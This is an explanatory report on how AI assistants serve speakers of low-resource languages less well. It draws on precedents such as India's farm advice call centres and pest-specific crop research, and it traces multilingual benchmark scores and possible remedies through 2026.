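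Björkegren thinks early users in poor countries are mostly wealthier people, who may do office work and speak a global language. This would explain why Claude users in countries with little AI use are more likely to ask for help with programming. If Björkegren is right, today's users in those countries are probably the people the answer gap hurts least, because they can write in English and afford a doctor or lawyer if they doubt the answer. Later users are more likely to have cheap phones, speak only a local language and have fewer alternatives. The average loss per question could therefore grow as AI spreads, even if the models don't get worse.

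### Do people notice worse answers?

A mother who notices that an assistant is unreliable in Kinyarwanda can stop using it, but she then loses any benefit better advice would have brought. If she doesn't notice, she may follow its advice and end up worse off than she would have been without the assistant. Researchers can't distinguish these losses, one seen in low use and the other in misplaced reliance, from a country's usage rate alone.

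The shortfall Misra and colleagues found and the rarity of African languages in Daepp and Slaughter's sample suggest that some people notice when quality is lower in their language. But they may be noticing poor writing rather than inaccuracy. A Hausa speaker can see that a reply is in Swahili, as some replies from a small model were, but a wrong dose in good Hausa looks like a correct one. If an assistant's writing improves faster than its accuracy, it could attract more users and lead more of them to follow bad advice.

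Surveys of trust are a poor guide to how much a country uses AI. Microsoft cites Edelman's 2025 survey, which put trust in AI at about 67% in the United Arab Emirates and 32% in the United States, with the Western European average close to the American figure. Use is also far higher in the UAE, but the link between trust and use is weak among rich Western countries. France's rate of use was about one and a half times the American rate in early 2026, although Western Europeans on average trust AI no more than Americans do. Microsoft also mentions strongly positive views of AI in Thailand, where only 13.4% of working-age people used it in the second quarter.

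These surveys ask about AI in general, and they include people who never use it. Someone can be optimistic about AI and still check a dose with a nurse, or distrust technology companies and still copy a chatbot's answer without reading it closely. Björkegren reports that in Anthropic's interviews, people in low- and middle-income countries were more optimistic about AI and less worried about jobs, but these attitudes don't show how often they check its answers.

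Experiments that measure what people do are more informative. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou's study of overconfident answers also tested how far people rely on them. Participants were more likely in Japanese than in English to discount expressions of doubt and rely on the answer anyway. A warning that works in one language may therefore need different wording in another. The study didn't include a low-resource language, though.

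People in countries that use Claude less may rely on it more heavily. After adjusting for the kinds of task, Appel and colleagues found in Claude's usage records that people in these countries were more likely to hand over a whole task, while people in high-use countries more often asked for explanations or worked on a draft with the model. Handing over a task may leave fewer chances to catch mistakes along the way, but it isn't the same as blind trust, since a programmer who asks for a complete program can still run it to see if it works.

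The clearest evidence that people fail to notice weak advice comes from professionals. Health workers in the Nigerian clinic study nearly always thought the model had helped, although the doctors who examined the same patients saw little improvement. Parents and farmers usually know less about the subject than these workers did, so they may be no better at noticing weak advice. But they sometimes find out within days or months whether the advice worked, which the health workers did not.

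Daepp and Slaughter's sample can't show how often people leave after a bad answer, because it excludes anyone who gave up before their fifth conversation. Björkegren suggests that AI companies publish how often people abandon conversations in each language, and each language's share of queries in every country. The language shares would show how many people use local languages. Abandonment rates would also help, but they could mislead.

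Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in Kinyarwanda, of which 50 are wrong in English and 150 in Kinyarwanda. English speakers notice half of the wrong answers and abandon those conversations, 25 in all. If Kinyarwanda speakers notice only one wrong answer in six, they also abandon 25 conversations. The abandonment rates would be identical, but 125 wrong answers would go unnoticed in Kinyarwanda, compared with 25 in English.

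Continued use doesn't prove that people haven't noticed an assistant's errors, because those with the fewest alternatives have the most reason to keep using one they don't fully trust. A family far from a clinic, for example, still does well to follow an assistant it knows is wrong 15% of the time, because its fallback is to wait and hope.

A developer could learn more by having experts mark a random sample of real answers in each language as right or wrong, then comparing what users did after each kind. If Kinyarwanda speakers rephrase the question, switch to English or leave more often after wrong answers, they notice at least some of the errors. If they behave the same after both, misplaced reliance is the greater worry. The developer would have to compare questions of similar difficulty, since people may ask again about a hard subject even when the first answer was right.

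Daepp and Slaughter propose treating the release of a better model as a natural experiment, to see whether people use it more in the languages where it has improved. Such a study would also need the experts' marks from before and after the release, because a rise in Hausa conversations could mean that people had noticed more accurate answers, or only that the new model wrote better Hausa.

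## What earlier technologies show about uneven benefits

AI assistants are too new for anyone to have measured what a decade of unequal advice does to harvests or incomes, but older services and inventions have longer records. The closest precedent is a telephone service for farmers. In the mid-2000s, India's agriculture ministry opened the Kisan Call Centers, which farmers could ring for free to ask trained agronomists about seeds, pests, fertiliser and irrigation. The centres took fewer than 1,000 calls a year at first. After a large advertising campaign, they took at least 500,000 a year from 2009 and more than four million a year from 2015.

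The agronomists answered only in the official language of the state where the caller had registered the phone. India redrew its state borders along linguistic lines in 1956, but many people near the borders speak a neighbouring state's language. A Gujarati speaker in Gujarat could therefore get advice that a Gujarati speaker just across the border in Hindi-speaking Rajasthan could not.

### Farmers on either side of a state border

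Gupta, Ponticelli and Tesei (2024), in *Language Barriers, Technology Adoption and Productivity*, treated this as a natural experiment. They divided India into 10 km by 10 km squares and kept those within 50 km of a state border. For each square, they calculated the language mismatch, which is the share of speakers of India's official languages whose language is not that of their own state. The mismatch averaged 13%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points. They then compared how calls, farming methods and yields changed after 2007 in squares on opposite sides of the same stretch of border.

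The comparison is fair only if the two sides were otherwise alike. Gupta and colleagues checked 26 characteristics, including literacy, religion, caste, electricity and mobile coverage, and found that only the presence of a post office varied with language mismatch. Seed use and yields had also followed similar trends on both sides before the service expanded. Farmers could not easily avoid the language rule by crossing the border, because the system routed calls by where the phone was registered.

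In squares with one standard deviation more language mismatch, every 100 farmers made 0.9 fewer calls a year, a drop equal to 37% of the average. The share of land under high-yielding seeds was 1.3% lower, fertiliser use 0.7% lower, irrigation 1.4% lower and crop yields 0.6% lower. If the effect is proportional, yields would be about 2.6% lower where no official-language speaker knows the state's language than where all of them do.

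The evidence on yields is weaker than the evidence on calls. India's official statistics give yields only by district and crop, so Gupta and colleagues had to estimate each square's yield from the crops that grew there in 2000. The estimates for two squares in the same district therefore differ only because the squares grew different crops. Satellite images avoid this problem because they show how green the fields are in each village. The satellite estimates were also negative, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

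In an earlier draft, revised in August 2023, Gupta and colleagues relied on the satellite measure. They found no effect on productivity within five years and a loss of 1% over ten. They also reported 22% fewer calls and 2.3% less use of high-yielding seeds. The effects go in the same direction in both drafts, but their sizes depend a good deal on the method.

The effect on seeds is surprisingly large for so few calls. In an average square, one standard deviation more mismatch meant about 46 fewer calls a year and, if all farmers have equal amounts of land, about 18 fewer farmers using high-yielding seeds. Some of those farmers would probably have heard the advice from a neighbour who called, rather than calling themselves. Callers tended to be better educated than other farmers, and others are more likely to consult educated farmers, so one blocked call can leave several households without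 useful advice.

Kellogg Insight's *How an Advice Hotline Is Making Farmers in India More Productive* (2020) describes a version of the research from that year that used a different comparison. Between 2008 and 2010, phone companies built about 7,000 government-funded mobile towers in rural India. Where most people spoke an official language, a one-standard-deviation increase in mobile coverage was associated with 1.3% higher yields. Where most people spoke one of the country's roughly 100 unofficial languages, which the call centres did not offer, better coverage brought no such gain. Phone access apparently did little for these farmers' crops when no one at the call centres could understand them.

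The least productive farmers seemed to gain the most from the call centres. The trial of an AI adviser for Kenyan businesses found the opposite. This may be because the call centres' agronomists usually gave a farmer one specific answer, such as how much urea to apply per acre, while the AI adviser offered several strategies to choose from.

### Blocked access and wrong answers

The border comparison measures the losses of farmers who can't ask for advice, but it provides little evidence about the harm from wrong answers. Among people whose first language was not their state's, only about 8% spoke the state's language as a second language, so most of the rest had little reason to call. Farmers who got through reached a trained agronomist, whose advice took account of the local soil and climate. Some may still have had trouble communicating, since 18% of surveyed users did not agree that advisers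 understood and replied in their language.

An AI assistant will usually answer a Gujarati speaker wherever she lives, though perhaps not as well as it answers an English speaker. The farmer who can't use the call centre is like the family in the clinic example that has no assistant, not the family that has a weaker one.

For a farmer who knows how reliable her assistant is, the loss from the answer gap is no larger than the loss from blocked access, provided the questions and the quality of the best advice are similar in both cases. A farmer who overrates the assistant could lose more from the answer gap. When she can't reach the call centre, she plants her usual seed, but a wrong answer might persuade her to buy seed that fails.

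Language can also block the flow of knowledge inside a company. *Language barriers in multinationals and knowledge transfers* (Guillouët, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed multinational firms in Myanmar and found that language barriers impeded interactions between foreign managers and the local managers they supervise. These managers work together and have good reason to talk, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to farmers and distant call centres.

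### What phone advice did for harvests

Field trials of telephone advice give a more direct test, because researchers randomly chose who received the advice. In *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2020) evaluated a voice service for cotton farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years. The sample was 1,200 farmers in 40 villages, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*. Farmers trusted the service, relied less on earlier sources of information and consistently adopted the inputs it recommended. Their use of recommended seeds rose by 0.09 standard deviations, or by 0.11 after allowing for advice that spread to other farmers.

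Yet in their published paper, Cole and Fernando found no systematic gain in yields or profits. In a 2016 draft, they had reported yields 28% higher for cumin and 8.6% higher for cotton among farmers who also got reminders, and had estimated a tenfold return on each dollar spent. Farmers were also willing to pay less for the service, on average, than it cost to provide, so a company that depended on their fees would have lost money.

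Other trials had similar results. Gupta and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which text messages temporarily raised small sugarcane growers' yields, and an Indian study in which weather and price messages had no significant effect on farming practices or productivity. *Using Satellites and Phones to Evaluate and Promote Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Cole, Harigaya and colleagues, 2025) found that a cheap service that tailored advice to Indian farmers' soil improved their self-reported fertiliser management.

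The largest body of evidence comes from East Africa. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six trials of text messages, covering 128,000 farmers. The messages raised the odds that a farmer followed the recommendation by 22% (95% confidence interval 16% to 29%). If 10% of farmers would have followed it anyway, that raises the share to about 12%. Few single trials could detect an effect that small, but Fabregas and colleagues judge the messages cheap enough to be worth sending. Repeating a message helped a little, and the effects diminished over time.

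Neither more detailed information nor follow-up phone calls made farmers more likely to follow the recommendations. This challenges the expectation that better local fit will change what farmers do. But every farmer in these trials received advice that the researchers thought sound, and the trials measured whether farmers followed it. More detail might still make advice more profitable for those who act on it. The trials also didn't test advice meant for another country, which an AI assistant with poor local fit can give.

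Harvests may respond slowly because advice is only the start of learning. *Why farmers struggle to adopt new agricultural technology* (Phillips, Laajaj and Macours, 2026), a podcast, describes a study in which the most skilled farmers tried new methods first, made the most mistakes and lost the most. They kept experimenting each season until the methods became profitable, and their neighbours then copied them at a fraction of the cost. A trial that ends after two seasons could therefore record the early losses and miss the benefits. That would also fit the earlier call-centre draft, in which productivity differences appeared only over ten years.

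There is clearer evidence that phone advice has changed what farmers buy than what they harvest. Similarly, AI advice in Kenya's clinics improved clinicians' records more clearly than patients' health. A study that measures only whether people follow advice could therefore overstate the welfare loss from worse advice.

### Technology designed for somewhere else

Even a farmer who reaches a good adviser gains little if nobody has developed a seed that suits her land. Economists call an invention inappropriate when it works best in the conditions of the country that produced it. In 1969, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued that technical progress often improves only one way of producing something. A better control system for an automated textile mill, for example, doesn't help people who weave by hand. Later work, such as Frances Stewart's in the 1970s and Basu and Weil's in 1998, examined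 inventions that need more capital than poor countries have.

Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti used a 2001 model to explain why inventors would produce such technology even without ill will or barriers to copying. Suppose 60% of workers are skilled in a rich country and 10% in a poor one, and all workers start out equally productive. One invention raises skilled workers' output by 50% and unskilled workers' by 10%, while another does the reverse.

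| | Gain in the rich country (%) | Gain in the poor country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invention that mainly helps skilled workers | 34 | 14 |
| Invention that mainly helps unskilled workers | 26 | 46 |

An inventor who earns most of her money in the rich country will choose the first. If the poor country then gets it free on the same day, the poor country's output rises by 14%, but it falls further behind the rich country.

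In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) model how far behind such a country would fall when poorer countries adopt techniques from the world's technological frontier. A given effort brings in new techniques at the rate *θ* × *b*(*q*, *ι*). Absorptive capacity, *θ*, is firms' ability to use outside knowledge, which depends on such things as schooling and management. The country's technology relative to the frontier is *q*, and *ι* measures how badly frontier techniques suit local conditions. The rate *b* falls as *q* rises, because a country closer to the frontier has less left to copy, and it also falls as *ι* rises.

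These two forces eventually balance. A country with a large mismatch adopts techniques slowly and falls behind, but it then has more to copy, until it grows as fast as the frontier again and the gap between them holds steady. The paper plots the model with *b* proportional to *q*^−1.1. With that value, a mismatch that makes every effort at adoption 20% less productive lowers the country's long-run income by about 18%.

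### Pests that breeders neglect

It is hard to measure how much this matters, because countries that differ from the United States in climate or skills also differ in wealth, government and much else. *Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) measures it in farming by comparing the pests and diseases that attack each crop in each country.

Companies have, for example, genetically modified maize to poison the corn rootworm, which American growers call the "billion-dollar bug". Those varieties work less well against the maize stalk borer, which lives in sub-Saharan Africa and destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's maize each year. A Kenyan farmer could buy the most advanced seed and still be protected mainly against a pest that harms farmers elsewhere.

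Patent records suggest that this example is typical. In a presentation of the research, Moscona (2023) reports an average of 57.2 agricultural patents worldwide for each pest or disease found in the United States and 11.1 for each one not found there. The imbalance is proportionally greater among pests confined to one country, so it probably isn't just a result of American pests being more widespread. Pests found only in the United States had 42.1 patents each, compared with 1.9 for those found only in India and 1.0 for those found only in Brazil.

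In the 2022 version of *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry calculated how much each pair of countries differs in the pests that attack each crop. Two countries might share most of their wheat pests but few of their maize pests. If new wheat varieties then spread between them more readily than new maize varieties, distance and politics can't be the reason, because they are the same for both crops. The analysis also controls for each crop's importance in each country. For the median crop and pair of countries, the mismatch in pests reduced the transfer of new varieties by 30%. Only mismatch with the three countries that produced the most varieties of a crop had a detectable effect.

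Harvests followed the same pattern. Production of a crop was 0.43 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of pest mismatch with the leading research countries. Places with unusual pests may also have poor land for the crop, so Moscona and Sastry controlled for the yields that soil and climate would permit, and the estimate changed little. When they measured mismatch with each of the world's other countries in place of the research leaders, the estimated effects centred on zero.

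The places that lead agricultural research have changed over time, and the benefits have shifted with them. The Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s moved some plant breeding to the tropics, and production then grew more where local pests resembled those around the new breeding centres. In recent decades, as American biotechnology advanced, the gains went to places with pests like America's. Deliberately redirecting research can therefore work, but it mostly helps places similar to the ones it targets.

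Moscona and Sastry used a model in which farmers choose crops and seeds and prices adjust to estimate how much these effects contribute to world inequality. They compared the real world with a hypothetical one in which researchers know as much about neglected pests as about those in the leading countries. The comparison implies that inappropriate technology explains 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. If one country produced 100 units more per farmer than another, the gap would typically shrink to between 80 and 85 units in the hypothetical world.

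Moscona and Sastry describe this imaginary world as intentionally extreme, since someone would have to pay for an enormous amount of research. They also estimate that other causes explain at least 80% of the differences. Even so, 15–20% is a large share for one kind of mismatch in one industry, and it arises even if nobody prevents poor farmers from buying foreign seed.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

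Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied when technologies reach each country and how intensively people then use them. A technology can arrive early and still be little used. For example, a country may get its first telephone only a few years after the United States but have just one telephone for every hundred people half a century later.

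Comin and Mestieri found that the delay between rich and poor countries' first use of a technology has shrunk, but the difference in how intensively they use it has grown. Their data cover two centuries and, in a 2014 version, 25 major technologies. They could estimate delay and intensity separately because, on a graph of a technology's use over time, a late arrival shifts the curve to the right, while low use shifts it down.

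If the best available technology improves by 2% a year, a country that adopts everything 50 years late works with technology about 37% as productive as the leader's. With a ten-year delay, the figure is about 82%. Shorter delays should therefore have brought incomes much closer together. In Comin and Mestieri's account they did not, because poor countries used the new technologies much less intensively than rich ones after adopting them. Delays explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for the divergence in the twentieth.

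In a 2013 version of the paper, the two patterns together accounted for 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. The published abstract gives no percentage and states only that the productivity they imply "resembles the actual evolution" of world incomes. The patterns don't show why people in poor countries use technologies less. Weak schooling or unreliable electricity could hold down both incomes and the use of machines.

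AI resembles the more recent technologies in this history. Assistants reached most countries almost at once, and the large differences are in how much people use them. But Comin and Mestieri's measures rely on the assumption that a telephone or a tractor does much the same job everywhere. Two countries could have the same number of AI users asking the same number of questions, yet one could get worse answers, and figures on use alone would not show this.

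### How far the comparison with AI holds

In Moscona and Sastry's model, the damage from mismatch depends on how much of a technology is specific to a place. A seed's resistance to corn rootworm is useless where there are no rootworms. An AI model's knowledge of biology or arithmetic is useful in any country, which may be why the best assistants do nearly as well on medical exams in Swahili as in English. Advice on planting dates, tenancy law and school syllabuses is more like the seed, because most of the answer depends on the place.

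A single model can also learn about many places. A model that has learned Kenyan planting calendars can still advise a farmer in Iowa, whereas a breeder has to choose which pests a variety will resist and can't change that choice once the seed is packaged. People who run a local service can add what the model's developer left out, as Penda Health did when it wrote Kenyan guidelines into its clinical tool. A shortage of Kinyarwanda text can be reduced, unlike differences in ecology, which Moscona and Sastry point out are essentially permanent.

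Software is also far easier to correct and distribute than a new crop variety, which takes years to breed and get to farmers. A developer can replace a model overnight for everyone who uses it. The obstacle created by the call centres' language rule would be especially easy to remove. The ministry would have had to find Gujarati-speaking agronomists to serve Rajasthan, but an assistant that can answer in Gujarati can do so on either side of the border for the same price. Blocked access caused the best-documented loss in this history, and AI is thus better placed to reduce that loss than any of the others.

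However, cheap copying doesn't ensure that anyone does the original work. Scientific knowledge about pests is also cheap to share, yet inventors concentrated on American pests because they chose their subjects according to who would pay. Suppose 100 million English speakers would each pay $1 a year for an improvement, and 10 million Kinyarwanda speakers would each pay five cents. The improvement would earn $100 million a year in English and $500,000 in Kinyarwanda, even if it cost the same to make in both languages.

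Acemoglu (2022) suggested in a presentation that this bias may be getting stronger, partly because large datasets let firms target their inventions more precisely at the customers they want. He also argued that technology is moving further towards replacing labour, that AI is worsening this trend, and that the gap in relevant skills between rich and poor countries has grown. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson warn that AI designed to save on whatever is scarce in rich economies may suit poorer ones badly and widen the income gap. These arguments are theoretical, and neither work measures AI's effects in poor countries.

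In Moscona and Sastry's model, the growth of agricultural research in Brazil, Russia, India and China is good on balance for the world's least productive countries, because it covers some of the pests that those countries face. Chinese AI developers, whose models are popular in Africa, won't necessarily bring a similar benefit, because their training text is no closer to Zulu than that of American developers. In the *HealMed* medical tests, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B did far worse in Zulu than Google's much smaller Gemma 3 27B. The benefits of AI seem to depend on which languages and places a developer chooses to cover, not on where the developer is.

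Even with better software, farmers would still face other limits. High-yielding seeds need fertiliser and a reliable supply of water to yield well, and many users of the AI farm services in Kenya and India may be unable to find or afford these. An assistant also can't shorten a growing season. Laajaj and Macours argue that reducing the cost of each failed attempt would change what is possible for millions of farming households. A good assistant might do that by steering farmers away from experiments that others have already tried, but bad advice would lead to more failed seasons. The boldest farmers, from whom their neighbours learn, would probably be the first to follow it.

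These differences make it unsafe to apply the historical percentages to AI. The 15–20% figure comes from a sector where, by some estimates, pests and diseases destroy at least half of potential output, and where a seed suited to the wrong place can't be edited. The 0.6% yield loss comes from farmers who could not ask for advice at all but would have spoken to an expert if they could.

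## Whether the gap is narrowing, and what it costs to close

A developer can improve an AI model for all its users at once, so the answer gap could shrink much faster than the inequalities that earlier technologies left. Successive models' scores on the same translated questions are the best indication of whether it has shrunk.

The gap can narrow by one measure while it widens by another. Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 80% in Swahili, and its successor scores 98% and 94%. The gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to 4, but Swahili speakers now get three times as many wrong answers as English speakers (6% compared with 2%), up from twice as many (20% compared with 10%). The gap in points matters more for estimating the size of the loss, which depends on the difference in error rates and the stake. The ratio of errors is a better measure of how unequally a service treats its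 users.

The accuracy gap between two languages can shrink even as the ratio of their error rates grows. In August 2024, OpenAI published scores on a test translated into five African languages. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.9% in English and from 26.1% to 58.5% in Hausa. The gap fell from 54 points to 35, but the ratio of Hausa errors to English errors rose from 3.8 to 6.8. Northern Sotho, a South African language, fell further behind English on both measures. Its accuracy rose only from 26.9% to 37.4%, so the gap grew from 53 points to 57 and the error ratio from 3.7 to 10.3.

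### Scores since 2024

The gap has since narrowed sharply on both measures, at least for the best models. An early version of Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, a page for software developers, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Professional translators translated the questions into the other languages. The latest version of the page covers Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, but gives each score only as a percentage of the model's English score: 99.4% in Hindi, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba.

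The table compares the two models using an assumed English score of 95% for Fable 5.2. This score is plausible because Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the preceding model, Fable 5.1, averaged 94.0% across 42 languages.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024: score (%) | Gap (points) | Errors relative to English | Claude Fable 5.2, 2026: estimated score (%) | Gap (points) | Errors relative to English |
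|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.1 | – | 1.0 | 95.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 80.5 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 94.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Swahili | 75.6 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 94.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Yoruba | 58.5 | 31.6 | 4.2 | 93.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The estimated gaps hardly depend on the assumed English score, but the ratios of error rates do. If Fable 5.2 scored 98% in English, the Yoruba gap would be 1.5 percentage points, and Yoruba speakers would get 1.7 times as many wrong answers as English speakers.

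Most of the improvement in Yoruba is recent. In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% of its English score in Yoruba and Claude Opus 4 reached 79%. Cheaper models have improved as well. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 46% of its English score in Yoruba and 65% in Swahili, while Haiku 5.5 reaches 87% and 94%. Anthropic's small model now has a smaller shortfall in these languages than its top model had in 2025, but 13% in Yoruba is still large.

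These figures probably overstate how good the newest models are. The 2026 test, Global-MMLU, is a later version of the 2024 one, and Anthropic ran it at the highest setting for "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on the test with maximum thinking than with none. Thinking takes time and uses extra tokens, so a charity running a telephone service might turn it off. MMLU is also old and public, and a model that has memorised a question in English may recognise it in Yoruba.

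Progress has been steadier at some companies than at others. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the standard version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than the earlier o3 in all 13 languages that OpenAI tested. The thinking version did only marginally better than o3 in Swahili and Yoruba.

Independent tests confirm that the best models are strong on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averages 93.2% on Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, which covers 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. But a model could have the same average and still do much worse in one language, for example by scoring 94.2% in 15 of the languages and 78% in the other.

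Results on benchmarks designed for particular regions are more mixed. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. This suggests that models now know a good deal about India as well as its languages. The African results are less encouraging, but they come from older models. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) used AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages, and found that every model did better in English than on average in the African languages. Translation into those languages was especially hard, even though GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 did relatively well overall.

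*LAG-MMLU* (2025) was the first benchmark to include Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast. Native speakers helped adapt a set of MMLU questions, and OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama. On these questions, Giriama speakers would have got about four times as many wrong answers as English speakers. Results in better-known African languages can't replace such tests. *IrokoBench* (2024), an African-language benchmark, warns that performance in Swahili doesn't represent the continent's more than 2,000 languages, most of which have far less digital text than Swahili.

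The extra cost of using African languages has also fallen. In Somide's figures, Yoruba needed 2.55 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.85 times as many with GPT-5's. The ratio fell from 2.11 to 1.42 for Igbo and from 9.68 to 7.37 for Amharic. Meta reduced the Amharic ratio more, from 9.67 with Llama 3.1 to 3.05 with Llama 4.

### What the tests leave out

The estimated gap for Yoruba shrank by about 30 points in two years, which is the best evidence in these scores that general progress alone will soon close the gap. But the scores don't show whether models improved because they became more capable in general or because developers worked on Yoruba in particular. If developers concentrate on languages that have a well-known test, speakers of Giriama may have to wait longer.

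Olofsson (2026) argues the opposite in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, citing SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark covering 517 African languages and 16 tasks. SAHARA showed a pronounced gap between English and most of those languages, including Hausa and Kinyarwanda. Olofsson also argues that benchmark scores measure coverage, not whether a service works for the people who rely on it. A model that can translate a sentence into Yoruba may still give unreliable health guidance in Yoruba.

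The gap is closing on written exam questions in the languages that Anthropic reports. But those questions are typed in a standard form of the language, while many people in poorer countries would ask aloud, in a local dialect, about something that depends on where they live.

Speech recognition may now cause more errors than gaps in a model's knowledge do. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes slow replies as well as misheard words. Suppose speech software understands 97% of questions in English and 80% in Swahili (invented figures), and a misunderstood question always gets a wrong answer. If the model then answers 95% of those it understood correctly in English and 94.2% in Swahili, users would get a correct answer 92% of the time in English but only 75% in Swahili. The gap would be 17 points, compared with less than one point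 for the model alone.

A translated test also treats each language as uniform. The Center for Global Development points out that Swahili differs between inland Congo and the Kenyan coast, and that how people mix languages can change with the subject. A good score in standard Swahili or Kinyarwanda is therefore only indirect evidence that software will understand a particular user.

The safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests may not carry over to other languages either. Olofsson describes a 2026 test in which models refused less than half as often in some West African languages as in English. Weak safeguards and wrong advice are separate problems, but both can remain after models' exam scores have converged across languages.

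The fit between AI advice and local conditions will probably improve more slowly than exam scores. MILU shows that models can learn stable facts about Indian history or law, but a model can't learn from old text which malaria drugs a clinic received this morning.

General progress in AI has nearly closed the gap in written knowledge for the best models in some widely spoken languages, but it can't be relied on to close it for speech, smaller languages or information that changes from week to week. Remedies that made sense in 2024 need reassessing, because the newest models no longer have some of the problems those remedies solved.

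### Translating through English

The cheapest remedy is to translate the question into English and the answer back. Wizwand's *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite* compares this with direct answers for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Translation raised accuracy from 74.1% to 77.8% in Arabic and from 73.9% to 76.3% in Korean. It made almost no difference in German and lowered accuracy in Japanese from 77.4% to 76.0%. The English score changed by 0.8 points although there was nothing to translate, so the smaller differences could be chance.

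Translation adds two steps to each question, which increases cost and delay, and the largest gain here was under four points. Fable 5.2's shortfall in Swahili is already below one point, so translation errors could easily lower its score by more than translation raises it. Translation still makes sense for a small model that runs on a clinic's own computer, though mainly for general questions.

Models often retrieve facts in English and translate only at the end, according to research from May 2025 cited in Startmag's *If you don't speak English, it's better not to ask the AI*, a summary of an *Economist* article. Stronger models may be better at this, in which case a separate translator adds little.

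### Supplying local documents

Retrieval, the method behind the Nepali legal prototype, can supply information that a model can't have learned in training, such as a new national guideline or this week's maize price. It should therefore remain useful however good models become at Kinyarwanda.

The benefit of giving a model documents to draw on is harder to quantify. The Nepali prototype's share of truthful answers doesn't show how the same model would have done without the documents. Excerpts from local Wikipedia articles moved health answers closer to those articles, but that doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

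Most of the cost comes from finding, checking and updating the documents, much of it by hand, as in the farm services in Kenya and Bihar. Tokens add to the cost, and an extract in Amharic can take seven times as many as the same extract in English. A service with guidelines in both languages could therefore store the English version and ask the model to reply in Amharic. That works only if the model can translate the advice accurately, and many local sources have no English version.

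### Training on local data

A service can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to Startmag, Tuka Alhanai and colleagues found that a small number of high-quality examples raised accuracy in a language by more than five percentage points. In 2024, that improvement would have closed about a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap in Swahili. The improvement is several times the whole gap estimated for Fable 5.2, so the newest models can't gain as much on this kind of test.

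Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit for pregnant women and newborns, went much further and adapted its service using more than a million real questions and answers about their health. The Center for Global Development cites Jacaranda's data as an example of what can make a service usable for one purpose, and calls such work costly and arduous. It doesn't report how much Jacaranda spent or how much the answers improved, so the cost of each extra correct answer can't be calculated.

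Such a collection is valuable because it records how women in Kenya describe their symptoms and what they worry about, which translated textbooks do not. But Jacaranda's data is proprietary, so a charity in Malawi that wanted to answer similar questions might have to collect its own.

Extra training on local languages can also fail. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models on teaching African languages to English speakers. Models with extra training on African languages did worse than the general models they were built from, and worse than some much smaller ones. The researchers suggest this was because the extra training included code, mathematics and artificial text, and because the task required explanations in English. A model can therefore improve in a language and still get worse at the task a service needs it for.

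Rapid progress in general models can also make fine-tuned models obsolete. A charity might spend a year fine-tuning a model for Yoruba, only for the next general model to do better without fine-tuning. The charity could still use the examples it collected to test the new model or train it further. For a small organisation, good data and tests are therefore likely to stay useful for longer than a particular model.

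### Having people check the answers

Human review can catch mistakes that the other remedies miss, but it is expensive. For Rwanda's community health workers, having experts check every answer would cost more than $13 million a year, about 200 times as much as the answers themselves.

Reviewing a random 1% would reduce that cost to about $130,000. This wouldn't protect patients whose answers nobody reads, but it would cover 150,000 answers and show which subjects produce the most mistakes. A service could also send the most dangerous questions to a nurse before replying. The benefit depends on whether software can recognise those questions, and one model labelled most cases that needed a doctor as routine.

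### New recordings and larger programmes

Better speech recognition requires new recordings. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a network of African researchers, aims to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in total, as well as material on health, farming, education and government services (Chair, 2026, *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*). Chair expects 500 hours to bring a speech model's word error rate close to 10%.

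That standard would be useful but not reliable. If errors were independent, a ten-word question would contain at least one about 65% of the time. Many of these errors would be harmless, but a mistake in a drug's name or a child's age could change the advice. The Hub also plans benchmarks for up to 100 African languages, which would help show where such mistakes remain.

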